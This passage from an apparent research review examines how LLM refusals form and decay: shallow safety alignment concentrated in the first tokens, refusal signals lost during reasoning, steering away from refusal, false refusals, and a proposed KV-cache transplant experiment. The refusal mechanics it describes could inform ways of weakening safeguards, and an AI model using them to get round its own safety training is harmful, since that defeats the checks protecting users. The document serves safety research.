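False refusals are the clearest evidence that individual words can influence refusal apart from the meaning of a request. But the alarming words in these tests were in the request itself, not in an unrelated earlier paragraph. Dai and Patel's harmless demonstrations that sounded dangerous had much the same effect as ordinary ones, which suggests that alarming words have less influence when they come earlier.

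### The opening words of a reply

The position of the fixed phrase may matter because refusal depends heavily on how an answer begins. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), safety training at the time mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens, and a model that began an answer without refusing was much more likely to continue with harmful content. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes this to the signal that adjusts the weights during training, which fades after the early tokens.

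Newer methods can extend the effect of safety training further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training reduced the log-probability of each token in unsafe answers. For tokens 20 to 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with the ordinary method, making a typical token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 with the new one, making it about 8,100 times less likely. The ordinary method therefore also had some effect beyond the opening.

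It is less clear how much such methods have changed the models people use. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. Its method trains a model to write an assessment and a decision before it answers, which moves most of the effect of training from the refusal phrase to the assessment. *HARC* (2026) instead trains models to link the harmfulness and refusal directions more closely, in the prompt and throughout the reply.

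Written reasoning doesn't always preserve a model's refusal signal. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites research in which many poorly aligned reasoning models recognised harmful prompts and kept a strong refusal signal through most of their reasoning, but lost it just before the answer. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that the signal can fall as soon as reasoning begins, although in one model it also fell for harmless requests. The reasoning itself also affects the outcome. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), steering a model away from refusal was less effective when the researchers kept its original reasoning than when they let it write new reasoning.

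An innocuous prime would therefore be most likely to change a refusal if it affected the first words of the answer or the reasoning. However, Dai and Patel's Llama model could open with a promise to help and still refuse.

### Transplanting the effect of a prime

To show that the internal state left by an innocuous prime changes how often a model refuses, researchers would have to transplant that state into another conversation and count refusals. No published experiment appears to have done this. Velmurugan used a similar method to swap internal states between prompts with different numbers, but measured which favourite animal the model named.

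For every token it processes, a model stores numbers called keys and values, which later tokens use through attention. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) further trained three small models to refuse harmless requests. When they copied the trained models' keys and values for the prompt into the original versions, those also refused. Copying in the other direction mostly stopped the refusals. Across the 12 trained behaviours they studied, tokens in the system message and the chat markers had a disproportionate influence.

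Their transplants were between models with different weights, and a tendency to refuse everything is much stronger than any likely effect of a paragraph about a kitchen. But the same method would work within one model, using the kitchen and records office conversations. The two paragraphs would need the same number of tokens so that the text after them had the same token positions in both conversations.

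Copying the stored numbers for every token before the fraud request would recreate the kitchen conversation, so the researcher would have to copy one part at a time into the records office conversation and leave the rest unchanged.

| Part copied from the kitchen conversation | What a higher compliance rate would indicate |
|---|---|
| The paragraph | The request or reply still draws on the paragraph directly |
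| The exchanges about train times | These exchanges carry the effect forward |
| The markers after the fraud request | The effect has reached the tokens where refusal seems to form |

A transplant might disturb the model whatever it contains, so as a control, the researcher should copy the same parts from a conversation with a different records office paragraph. The researcher could then measure harmfulness at the end of the fraud request and refusal at the end of the prompt to see which of the two signals the paragraph had changed. If neither changed but compliance rose, the cause would have to be something else, such as a shift along the Assistant Axis or a change in the first words of the reply.
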